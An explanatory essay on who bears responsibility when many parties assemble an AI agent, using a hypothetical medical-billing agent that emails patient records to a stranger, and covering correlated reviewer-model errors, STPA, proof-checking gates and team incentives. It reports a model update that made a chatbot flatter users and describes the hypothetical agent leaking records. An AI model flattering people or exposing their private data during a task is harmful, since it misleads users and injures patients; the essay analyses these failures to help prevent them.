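# Who is responsible for safety when many parties assemble an AI system

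## The parts of an assembled AI system and the parties who supply them

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations and people whose models, data, code, tools and services go into an AI system. Some large companies make almost every part of their own products. Many firms assemble theirs from parts that other organisations supply (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, 2026). When such a product harms someone, it is often unclear which contributors should have prevented the harm and which should pay for it.

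In the chain, upstream means closer to where a part is made, and downstream means closer to where the system is finally used. The terms are relative, so a company can be downstream of a chip maker and upstream of a hospital.

In a hypothetical case, developer A trains a general-purpose language model and lets anyone download it. B adapts that model to medical billing and uploads the result. C maintains a free agent framework, the software that lets a model carry out tasks instead of only producing text. D, a hobbyist, publishes a free program that agents can use to read email. Company E combines all four pieces into a billing agent and sells it to clinic F. The agent later sends patient records to a stranger.

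### The layers of a working agent

**Weights.** A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it produces from a given input. Training is expensive, so it is usually done by large developers such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, often with chips and datasets from other parties. Developer A knows what data it used and how it tested the model. It is also the right party to handle some risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model reproducing sensitive training data, which one fix to the model prevents more reliably than a separate filter in every product.

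A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet handles every request on its own machines, so it can watch for misuse and cut customers off. Developer A gave up that ability by publishing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that anyone can copy and modify published weights, and nobody can recall them. If A later publishes a safer version, the copies that B and E already hold will not change.

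**Fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning a model means training it further on extra data to suit a particular job. Companies, university groups and individuals all do this. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) cites Meditron, a version of Meta's Llama model for medicine. B can see its own billing data and can deeply change the model's behaviour, including behaviour that came from A's safety training. B then uploads the new weights to a registry, a public catalogue from which others download models. One registry, Hugging Face, held more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). A registry can take down a listing but can't remove the copies people have already made.

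**Hosting.** E can pay a hosting company such as Fireworks AI to run the model, or run it on machines E controls. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that with an outside host, each call to the model crosses into the host's systems, and the host logs it against a customer account. The host can trace heavy or suspicious use to an account and close that account, but it has no control over the agent's instructions or tools. If E runs the model itself, no outside host sees the traffic, which is attractive for patient data but also removes an observer who might have noticed something wrong.

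**Framework.** A language model on its own can only return text. The framework turns that text into action through a loop:

1. It sends the model its instructions, the task so far and a list of available tools.
2. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool.
3. The framework runs the tool and adds the result to the record of the task.
4. It sends the longer record back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

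*Context Engineering* (2026) divides the software around the model into control logic, tools, memory, and policies that set what the agent may do and when it must ask a person. All four can stay in place when a developer replaces the model.

AI companies make some of the main frameworks, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and Microsoft's AutoGen. LangGraph and CrewAI are also widely used. The makers' choices affect safety because, according to *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), the framework determines how tools connect, how far the agent's actions are isolated from the rest of the computer and where safety checks run. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI's SDK has ready-made guardrails, LangGraph has checkpoints that let someone interrupt and replay a run, and Anthropic's SDK has a permission system.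 The paper also finds that none of the five frameworks narrows an agent's permissions when one agent hands a job to another, or produces a lineage record showing where data came from and what happened to it. Whoever deploys the agent has to add both features.

C can change the defaults for everyone by publishing a new version. But C gives away code that runs on other people's machines, and usually can't see what they build with it.

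**Tools and skills.** D's program is a tool server, which offers an agent actions or data through a shared protocol such as the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic developed that protocol and later contributed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) note in *Untangling AI Openness*. A skill is a simpler package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for one kind of task. The makers of tools and skills range from large software companies to people like D working in the evenings. D can rewrite the tool at any time and, if D also runs the server, can see the requests that reach it. But if E downloaded a copy, D may not know about E.

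**Product.** E is the integrator, the party that combines components into something a customer can use. It chooses the parts, writes the agent's standing instructions, grants permissions and decides which actions need a person's approval. It also sees more of the running system than any other party. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists what a company running a system can monitor, including users' behaviour, inputs and outputs, the model's internal computations and its written reasoning. The company can respond by logging activity, filtering content or shutting the system down, and it can confine the agent to a restricted environment from the start.

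E knows much less about what happened upstream. It did not see A's or B's training data. Brown (2023) warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that firms selling directly to customers, which are often small, may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk in what they sell, and so depend on information from their suppliers.

**Use.** Only Clinic F sees the real bills, the real patients and the agent's mistakes. It can change settings, have staff check outgoing messages, or stop using the product, but it knows little about the product's components. Brown describes a similar chain in which a hospital buys a tool for finding cancer in lung X-rays, and the tool's developer bought a voice-recognition model from another company. The hospital's contract is with the tool's developer, not the company that supplied the voice model.

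Real chains are less orderly than this sequence. Srikumar and colleagues stress that steps happen in parallel, repeat or drop out, and that one company may occupy several layers. The European Union's AI Act also has its own categories, under which E would be a "provider" and F a "deployer". Each party can see only so far along the chain, and researchers call that limit the accountability horizon.

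### Open weights and open-source software

A's model and C's framework are both called "open", but E gets very different things from each. C's framework is open-source software, which means its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the code. Nobel and colleagues describe how this arrangement came to depend on a single component, the source code. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache require little beyond credit to the original project. "Copyleft" licences such as the GPL require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms. Under either kind of licence, E can read C's code before relying on it.

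E would learn almost nothing from reading A's weights, because they are a very long list of numbers. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) compares source code to a complete blueprint and open weights to the finished artifact. B can alter the weights, which is why they matter so much for safety. But without the training data and code, neither B nor E can rebuild the model or check what went into it.

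Developers publish different amounts, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) sorts the common terms roughly as follows.

| Term | What the developer releases |
|---|---|
| Fully open-source AI | Weights, architecture, training code, training data and documentation, enough for a stranger to rebuild the model |
| AI that meets the Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Weights, architecture, code for running the model and a detailed description of the training data |
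| Open weights | Weights and code for running the model, without the training data |
| Partially open | Some components under open licences, with restrictions on others |

A model is open-weight if the public can download and change its weights, whatever else its developer publishes. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition accepts a description of the training data in place of the data itself, a choice that critics still dispute. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes other ways to classify openness, including a six-step gradient by the researcher Irene Solaiman, from fully closed to fully open, and the three-tier Model Openness Framework. Nobel and colleagues think any single scale is too crude. They separate eight components, including computing power, data, system prompts and human labour, and argue that each can be more or less open independently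 of the others.

Many downloadable models come with licences that set conditions on their use, but those conditions can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. For A, a clause against careless medical use would therefore be a weaker control than the power to switch off an account.

### How many parties there are

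The example has six parties. Cen and colleagues tried to count the organisations in the actual network and found about 9,700 in more than 13,000 public documents.

The researchers began with 36 model providers, including OpenAI, Mistral and Hugging Face. For each one, a program searched Google month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, using words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing", and saved the pages it could open. A language model then read each page twice and extracted pairs of connected parties with a description of the tie. One chain in the data runs from OpenAI to Microsoft to ByteDance, which had access to OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud service. After the researchers merged duplicate names, removed weak or unclear entries and dropped any actor with fewer than three mentions, 4,520 actors and 37,472 links remained.

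The links in the data look fairly reliable. The researchers checked 50 at random against the original pages: 45 were right in every detail they examined, one had the wrong status, and four could not be checked, for instance because the page had gone. Missing links are a bigger problem. Companies keep many deals private. The program could not read pages behind paywalls, it searched in English from a San Francisco location, and its starting list favours ties close to the big model providers. About 80% of the links in the filtered data, counted month by month, rest on a single document, which suggests that many others left no public document at all.

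The analysis probably covers free components least well. When E downloads C's framework or D's tool server, nobody signs a deal or issues a press release, so searches for partnerships and investments tend to miss the connection. D would be left out anyway, because the analysis covers only organisations, not individuals. The figure of 9,700 is best read as a rough count of the network's commercial and institutional side.

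### Four senses of "responsible"

The question of who was responsible for the leak at clinic F could mean any of four things: who had the task of keeping the records safe, who could have prevented the leak, who has to answer for it, or who has to pay. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility" in the 1960s. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits that work with showing that earlier writers had misunderstood one another, and sometimes confused themselves, by using the word in different senses. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's list to AI, and most of what follows draws on their version.

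A party has a task when its role gives it duties. F, for example, has a duty to protect its patients' records. Porter and colleagues add that a sensible task is clearly stated, achievable with the party's means, and compatible with its other duties. Inspecting the model's training would not be a sensible task for F, because F has no means of doing it.

Being able to prevent harm depends partly on being a cause of it, but causation alone rules out few parties. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. The leak may have needed a model to choose the action, a framework to run it, a tool that reached the mailbox and a clinic that had switched the agent on, so nearly everyone from A to F could be a cause. It is more useful to ask who had a practical way to stop the leak. E, for example, could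 have required a person's approval before any record left the clinic.

In Gardner's account, being answerable means being able to explain oneself, by offering a justification or an excuse, when someone asks why one did something. We can ask E why it let the agent send messages unchecked. D can explain the code, but not a decision to use it in a clinic D had never heard of.

The law sets its own conditions for when a party must pay for a harm. In a negligence claim, the most common kind in English-speaking legal systems, the injured person must show that the other party owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. Someone who did nothing wrong can also have to pay. *What's my role?* (2024) cites vicarious liability, under which an employer, for instance, pays for an employee's wrong without having contributed to it.

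Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats an AI system as a person, so explanations and compensation have to come from people and institutions, not from the agent itself. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports an experiment on AI-assisted bail decisions in which participants nonetheless assigned similar levels of blame and liability to AI programs and humans, though they assigned tasks and obligations more to the humans.

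The four senses can easily apply to different parties, and the party that pays or takes the blame may have had little power to prevent the harm. Porter and colleagues write that liability tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who is often the easiest to sue. Their example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although investigators had documented engineering failures at the company. At clinic F, the staff member who was supposed to be watching the agent would be in the driver's position.

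## How parts that pass their own tests combine into an unsafe system

Suppose company E's billing agent has five components, each component fails on 1% of tasks, and a task goes wrong if any of them fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five work is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so the system fails on about 4.9% of tasks, almost five times as often as any one component. If the agent goes through its loop ten times and uses all five components each time, the chance of at least one failure rises to nearly 40%, although a good agent will notice and repair some of its mistakes.

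E could do this calculation from its suppliers' test results and get a useful first estimate. But the calculation assumes that parts fail independently and that the system fails only when a part does, and often neither is true.

### Checks that fail together

In a simple chain, correlation between failures helps. If all five components failed on exactly the same tasks, the system would fail on only 1% of them. Correlation is harmful when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes, for example if E adds a second model to review the agent's outgoing messages.

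Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the case where two models both accept the same false claim. The chance of that is

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would share an error on 0.5% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for models' written answers, the figure is 2.1%. In the worst case it is 5%, and the reviewer catches none of the errors that matter.

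Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and among more accurate models even when they came from different companies. A separate comparison of 349 models found the same pattern, and found more similar errors among models with the same underlying architecture. This matters for E because a reviewer model may well be derived from developer A's weights too.

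Buying the reviewer from another supplier helps less than one would hope. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. Another way of reading the models' judgements showed no improvement. Adding reviewers also has limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. These tests all used fixed questions and claims, so the exact figures won't carry over to a model that reviews a clinic's email.

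Two checkers can also fail together when they read the same bad data. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) analyses a standard safety device, a pair of identical processors that shuts down when their answers differ. The pair still passes on a wrong answer if both processors receive the same wrong input. If hobbyist D's tool leaves something out of an email, E's agent and E's reviewer will both miss it.

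### Accidents without a broken part

Safety engineers encountered this problem long before language models. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson wrote in *Engineering a Safer World*, as quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014). The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) gives an example from Washington state, where a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, they moved with their engines off, so the device disabled them and nobody could drive them ashore, even though the device and the ferry had both worked properly.

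*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets and produced gas. An automatic system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust, as designed, but this also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor burst, although no physical safety control had failed.

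The people at Moerdijk had believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. E runs the same risk if it relies on its tests of an old version after B or D publishes a new one.

The leak at clinic F could happen in a similar way, with every part meeting its specification. A stranger who shares a patient's name emails to ask about a bill. D's tool returns the sender's name and the text but not the address, as documented. B's model, which learned to answer billing questions fully, attaches the record under that name. E allows replies without human approval, reasoning that they only go to people who wrote first, so C's framework sends the message. No party has assigned any part to check that the sender is the patient.

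Leveson and Thomas list the conditions under which engineers can safely analyse parts one at a time:

- The parts operate independently.
- Each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole.
- There are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
- Analysts can examine interactions two at a time and add up the results.

None of these holds for an agent. The model's actions depend on what the tools return, and the framework feeds each result into the next decision.

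Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous states that lead to them. They draw the system as a set of controllers that act on processes and receive feedback. Then they look for actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances and work out how each could happen. For E, one such action is sending a reply before anyone has established who the recipient is. Analysts can find this problem even though no part is defective.

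The evidence for STPA is promising but limited. The 2018 handbook reports that it found every scenario that older methods found, and more. But Leveson's 2026 article notes that there are few scientific comparisons and that many published ones have weaknesses. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues for using the method on AI because filters, monitors and other safeguards could interact in ways that analyzing each one alone would miss.

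In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

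OpenAI controlled every part and tested the combined model, but still missed the updated model's tendency to flatter users. The standard test results looked good, and trial users liked the update. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured flattery. Testing the whole system is therefore necessary but not enough, because problems that the tests don't measure can go undetected.

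### Too many combinations to test

Testing every combination of parts for bad interactions becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. Twenty tools make 190 pairs, which a small team could test, but they also make 1,048,576 possible subsets. At a minute each, testing every subset would take about two years of continuous work. Even that would not account for the order in which the agent uses the tools, the versions installed or the data it processes.

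Testing the parts alone, or checking only the direct links between one ability and the next, can miss unsafe combinations. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden result together even when neither can reach it alone. For example, an agent that can read patient records and another that can send email outside the clinic could leak a record together, though neither could do so alone. Spera, who works at the software company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that security researchers have studied this problem for decades. Spera also examined about 900 records of multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several abilities at once. This figure does not measure how often such steps cause harm.

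The paper also offers a shortcut, which is to list everything the system can do and keep adding whatever those abilities jointly make possible until nothing new appears. If the forbidden result never appears, no smaller set of the same tools can reach it either, so one check replaces a million. This only works if someone has correctly recorded which abilities enable which others.

The check doesn't help E much, though. A billing agent has to read records and send messages, so the check will show that a leak is possible. E needs to know when the agent would actually leak records, and the shortcut fails for that question because adding a tool can change which of the other tools the model chooses to use, even though it never removes an ability.

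### Cascades

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" for the way components' effects build up as each one's output becomes another's input. They call the build-up itself a component cascade, in which one part may amplify, dampen or cancel what another does. A stakeholder cascade is the same chain described in terms of the people and organisations who control it, each of whom can usually see and change only their own part.

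They sort the changes that components make into five kinds, which all have a place in the billing agent.

| Kind of transformation | What it does | Example in the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentative | Adds information or abilities | D's tool supplies emails |
| Behavioural | Changes how the model processes information | B's fine-tuning and E's standing instructions |
| End-user contextual | Brings in a user's history or preferences | Clinic F's saved settings |
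| Restrictive | Removes or suppresses inputs or outputs | A privacy filter hides email addresses |
| Presentational | Changes format or layout | A template turns the answer into a letter |

These can easily work against each other. The privacy filter in the table is a sensible safeguard, but it also hides the information the model would need to distinguish two people with the same name.

Neumann and Singh's own example is a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff:

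1. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed."
2. A company database retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work.
3. An outside AI service judges whether this is a mental-health crisis and answers yes.
4. That answer sends a crisis intervention plan to the company's server.
5. The server passes the plan and the context to an open-weight model.
6. The model writes a therapeutic response to the supposed crisis, and the chatbot delivers it.

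A moment of stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report on file. This invented example shows why common kinds of audit would have trouble with such failures, though the paper doesn't measure how often they happen. An auditor who tested only the open-weight model would see a reasonable response to a crisis plan, while one who tested only the finished chatbot might notice the needless report but not learn which step caused it. Publishing the model's weights would not help much, since the database, the outside service and the code between them could all stay closed.

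The path through the system is not fixed either. If the outside service had returned a no, different components would have run next. The path is even harder to predict when agents choose their own tools as they work.

### Two experiments on supply chains

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares AI components to ingredients in a blended soup rather than Lego bricks, which keep their shape and can be taken apart again. Once one party has fine-tuned another's model, nobody can easily separate their contributions. The paper calls this non-modularity and tests two of the problems that supply chains create.

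**Explanations.** The first study imagines an employer who must explain why a hiring tool rejected someone. The tool relies on other companies' models, which the employer can't examine directly. Each company therefore explains its own model by estimating how small changes in the input would change the output, and the next company combines that estimate with its own. Every estimate contains some error. For a straight chain of d models, the researchers prove that

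final error ≤ Cᵈ⁻¹ × starting error + K(1 + C + … + Cᵈ⁻²)

where C and K depend on how noisy the estimates are and how strongly the models respond to their inputs. If C is greater than one, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The researchers also show that the limit is tight.

They then simulated chains of different lengths and widths, where width means the number of suppliers feeding each model. They used small neural networks and artificial data, with 50 trials and 100 inputs per trial. For each input, they compared the combined explanation with one made by probing the whole system at once. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as chains grew longer and wider. People who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to reverse the decision. The paper plots these trends but gives no single figure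 for the loss.

The result applies to numerical explanations of simple models, which are different from an agent's written account of its reasoning. It also depends on the employer having no practical way to probe the suppliers' models. E has a copy of B's weights and could probe them freely, so the problem would be worse for parts that E can use only through an online service.

The second study, on fairness, tested whether a choice made upstream limits what a developer can do downstream. The researchers trained more than 10,000 image classifiers on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds. Water birds usually appear against water, so a model can learn to classify the birds by the background. The researchers treated the background like a sensitive attribute such as race or sex, and called a model fair if it did not favour either background.

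Researchers trained base models with penalties for unfairness, varying both the definition of fairness and the size of the penalty. They then fine-tuned each model with a second set of penalties. Stronger penalties in base training worsened the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness that the fine-tuned models could reach. The definition of fairness used in base training affected those results more than the one used in fine-tuning.

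In the researchers' mathematical model, fine-tuning puts new weights on features that the base model has already learned. A downstream developer could undo the upstream constraint, but that requires larger weights, which push the developer further from its own fairness goal. Hopkins and colleagues stress that this is not an argument against fairness upstream, because leaving a constraint out is also a choice with downstream effects.

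The study used bird pictures, which are very different from medical billing, and it did not test safety training. If the same pattern holds for safety training in a medical billing system, A could not promise that its safety training would survive B's changes, nor could B assume that removing that training would leave everything else unchanged.

### What can be checked part by part

Engineers build nearly everything from parts, and it usually works. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, distinguishes properties we want most of the time from those we want all of the time. Judging a whole system by its parts works well for the first kind, such as a laptop rarely freezing. It is much less reliable for safety, which we want all of the time, so the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines. But some safety properties can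 be checked part by part.

Isolation is the clearest case. Aircraft computers run several programs on shared hardware but isolate them so that a fault in one cannot spread to another. Rushby explains that isolation alone can guarantee that information does not flow from one place to another. If D's tool runs where it can't reach the patient database, it can't leak that database, whatever its code does. But most useful systems need to pass some information. Isolation can ensure that every outgoing message goes through a filter, but not that the filter works well.

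A check before each action can enforce more detailed rules. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a program called the Airlock, which runs an agent's tool call only if the agent supplies a correct mathematical proof that the call respects an agreed contract. In the paper's example, a travel agent may commit at most €2,000 and may send a passport only to a named consulate. These limits hold even if the agent is malicious or someone has tricked it. In E's case, a rule that records may go only to approved addresses would hold whatever A and B had done to the model.

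Such a gate shifts the parties' trust to the Airlock's software and to the descriptions of what each tool does, which must be accurate. The parties also have to write the right contract, because the gate will let the record through if a stranger's address is on the approved list.

Engineers can also connect parts through explicit assumptions and guarantees. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that guarantees to keep refunds within an authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid information about the authorisation. If every assumption matches another part's guarantee, the guarantees can hold for the whole system, under certain technical conditions. Rushby objects that, in practice, people who write components for general use don't know what they will be joined to, so it takes luck or unusual foresight for the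 assumptions to fit. E needed D to pass on the sender's address, but this was in neither D's guarantees nor E's written assumptions.

*CONTINUITY* (2026) gives conditions that are together enough for security guarantees to hold across a whole pipeline of agent components. The starting information must be authentic, and earlier parts must supply what later parts require. No part may alter security-critical information without a verified reason. Authority may grow only through a separate grant, and untrusted data must stay marked as untrusted. The permission must match the exact action the system takes. D's tool would break the rule against altering information by dropping the address.

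Statistical guarantees can also be combined, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues. If each of five parts breaks its guarantee on at most 1% of tasks, at most 5% of tasks involve a broken guarantee, however correlated the failures are. Assuming independent failures would lower that limit only to 4.9%. But the limit applies only to harms that at least one guarantee covers, and only if the parts behave in the system as they did in their tests.

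For E's agent, the division looks roughly like this.

| Property | Can E establish it part by part? |
|---|---|
| D's tool cannot reach the patient database | Yes, if the isolation covers every route |
| Records go only to approved addresses | Yes, if every message passes the gate and the list is right |
| Known failures stay below a set rate | Yes, by adding the parts' limits, if test conditions match real use |
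| No combination of tools makes a leak possible | No, E has to check the full set together |
| The model still refuses what A trained it to refuse | No, E has to test again after B's fine-tuning |
| The system treats patients fairly | Not in general |
| Explanations of decisions are accurate | Not reliably, because errors can compound along the chain |
| A particular message suits its recipient | No, this depends on the model, the data and the situation together |

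The fairness entry is based on *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018), which shows that classifiers that are each fair alone can form an unfair system, and that seemingly unfair ones can form a fair one if combined carefully. A component's test results can therefore mislead E in either direction.

E can also avoid some of these questions by removing the hazard. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) recommends this over duplicate safeguards, along with simpler designs and looser connections between parts. Engineers can rule out whole classes of accident this way without predicting each one. If E's agent could draft replies but not send them, no combination of parts from A, B, C and D could email a record to a stranger. Someone at clinic F would have to press "send", and could notice a wrong address only if they could see it.

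## Why each contributor may leave safety to the others

Several parties could have prevented the leak at clinic F with little effort. D could have made the tool return the sender's address along with the name. B could have trained the model to request proof of identity. E could have required a check on every recipient, and F could have insisted on that check before switching the agent on.

All of this work could go undone without anyone being reckless. Each party could think the job belonged to someone else, each saw only part of the system, and each would have had to spend its own resources on precautions that mostly protected other people. These causes need different remedies. A clearer list of duties does little for a party that can't see the problem, and a party that gains nothing by acting needs more than better information.

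### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government decision, and in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) called this the problem of many hands. The usual answers were to blame whoever was in charge or to blame everyone together, but Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) later explained that blaming only the organisation makes its members either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did.

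The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. By then there had been warnings, including the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), examines how they apply to machine learning.

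The first barrier is the problem of many hands, which arises at several levels. No single person in a software company makes every decision. Different groups write different modules, the finished program depends on other people's programs, and the hardware can fail too. Machine learning adds another level, because many people have already worked on a pre-trained model such as A's before B receives it. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through these levels as a technical challenge that people can address.

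The second barrier is the habit of calling errors "bugs". Programmers have long described errors as a natural hazard of large programs, which implies that nobody is responsible for them. Better debugging tools have since made some of these errors avoidable, so leaving them in is now negligent. Machine learning makes errors easier to excuse again, because everyone expects a statistical model to be wrong sometimes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that was 94% accurate in testing. Its makers can attribute any single misdiagnosis to the expected 6% error rate, and if accuracy falls in real use, they can call that a bug as well.

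People also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The agent did leak the records at clinic F, but stopping at that explanation can keep people from asking who let it send email. The last barrier is ownership without liability, where software companies claimed property rights in their programs but disclaimed responsibility for what the programs did. That complaint fits a company selling access to a model better than it fits D, who also disclaims responsibility but earns nothing and keeps no control over the copies.

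### What each party can see

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) write that a typical company can see only one or two steps along the chain, a limit they call the accountability horizon. This limit most seriously affects risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a model was made and where people will use it. That knowledge is split between the maker and the user, and in many chains no party knows enough about both.

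The horizon can also move because different inputs can lead through different components, as in the chatbot example, so the full list of participants may become clear only after the event. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that suppliers check who their customers are, as banks do, but this would reveal only a step or two. They mostly discuss online services, whose suppliers have customer accounts. A, C and D give away files to download, so they may not have a list of customers to check.

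Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers who build parts of AI systems. The engineers generally accepted that AI could do harm, but they often placed the questions in responsible-AI guidelines outside their agency, capability or responsibility. They were based in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, and included staff at eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, along with four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects.

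- **Agency.** One participant compared the work to making a machine that makes pipe. A customer had bought the machine and turned the pipe into gun barrels, and the participant did not see how the machine's maker could have stopped that. Another said that the whole point of open source was that "you can't control that".
- **Capability.** A student building cancer-detection software did not know how X-ray machines gathered the images, and so could not judge the limits of the dataset. An engineer filling in a privacy questionnaire found questions about secure storage that only the IT department could answer.
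- **Responsibility.** An engineer who assembled translation demos from open-source parts expected the next engineer along to know about bias, and thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Another had no working time set aside for such questions, and nobody senior had asked for any.

Widder and Nafus connect these answers to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that other people can use without knowing what is inside. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but it also encourages developers to treat everything outside their own part as someone else's responsibility, including the people a program may hurt.

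Participants believed that control over harm grows as a product gets closer to a particular use, and upstream engineers said responsibility lay downstream. By that reasoning, people downstream should have accepted it, but one technical lead there left it to another department. The lead, whose company sold virtual-reality products to defence clients, was glad that program managers stood between the engineers and the users, and wanted to be in fewer customer conversations.

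The interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, because the researchers found participants partly through existing contacts and referrals. The study also predates today's agents. There were exceptions. One engineer watched video of garment workers working from six in the morning to nine at night, and realised that the client's "object tracking" project would record their rest breaks as idleness. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client left.

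### What each party gains

Even parties who understood the whole system perfectly might do nothing. Suppose a leak would cost 1,000,000 and has a 30% chance of happening. A, B, C, D and E can each spend 30,000 on a precaution that lowers the chance by five percentage points. Each precaution saves

0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000

in expectation, so all five are worth taking. But if the parties share the loss equally, a party that acts saves only a fifth of that, 10,000, and ends up 20,000 worse off. This is so whatever the other four do, and therefore nobody acts. Had they all acted, the chance would have fallen to 5%, and each party would have saved 50,000 for its 30,000.

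Now suppose E bears the whole loss, as some legal rules would arrange. E's precaution saves E the full 50,000, so E takes it. The other four now bear no loss and have even less reason to act than before, which leaves the chance of a leak at 25%. E could pay them to act, since any price between 30,000 and 50,000 would leave both sides better off. But E would have to find the right people and confirm that they did the work, and much of A's and B's work lies beyond E's accountability horizon. Concentrating the loss therefore helps most when the party that bears it can take the other precautions itself or pay others to take them.

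Dividing the loss differently can't solve the problem, because a party gains from taking a precaution only if it bears more than 60% of the loss, and two parties can't both bear that much.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, found the general form of this result. Members of a team produce something of value x together. Each member i chooses an effort aᵢ, which costs that member vᵢ(aᵢ), and receives a share sᵢ(x). The shares add up to x. Nobody can observe the others' efforts, only the total. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, works through the proof. The team as a whole does best when each member's last bit of effort adds as much value as it costs:

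∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

But a member who thinks only of their own share stops where

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, meaning every member receives all of any extra value. Since the shares add up to x, these rates must add up to one, so with two or more members they can't each equal one. Border points out that this argument covers only smooth sharing rules and gives a longer proof for the rest. Because nobody knows who slacked off, a fall in output has to bring every member a penalty large enough to deter slacking, and together those penalties exceed the fall itself.

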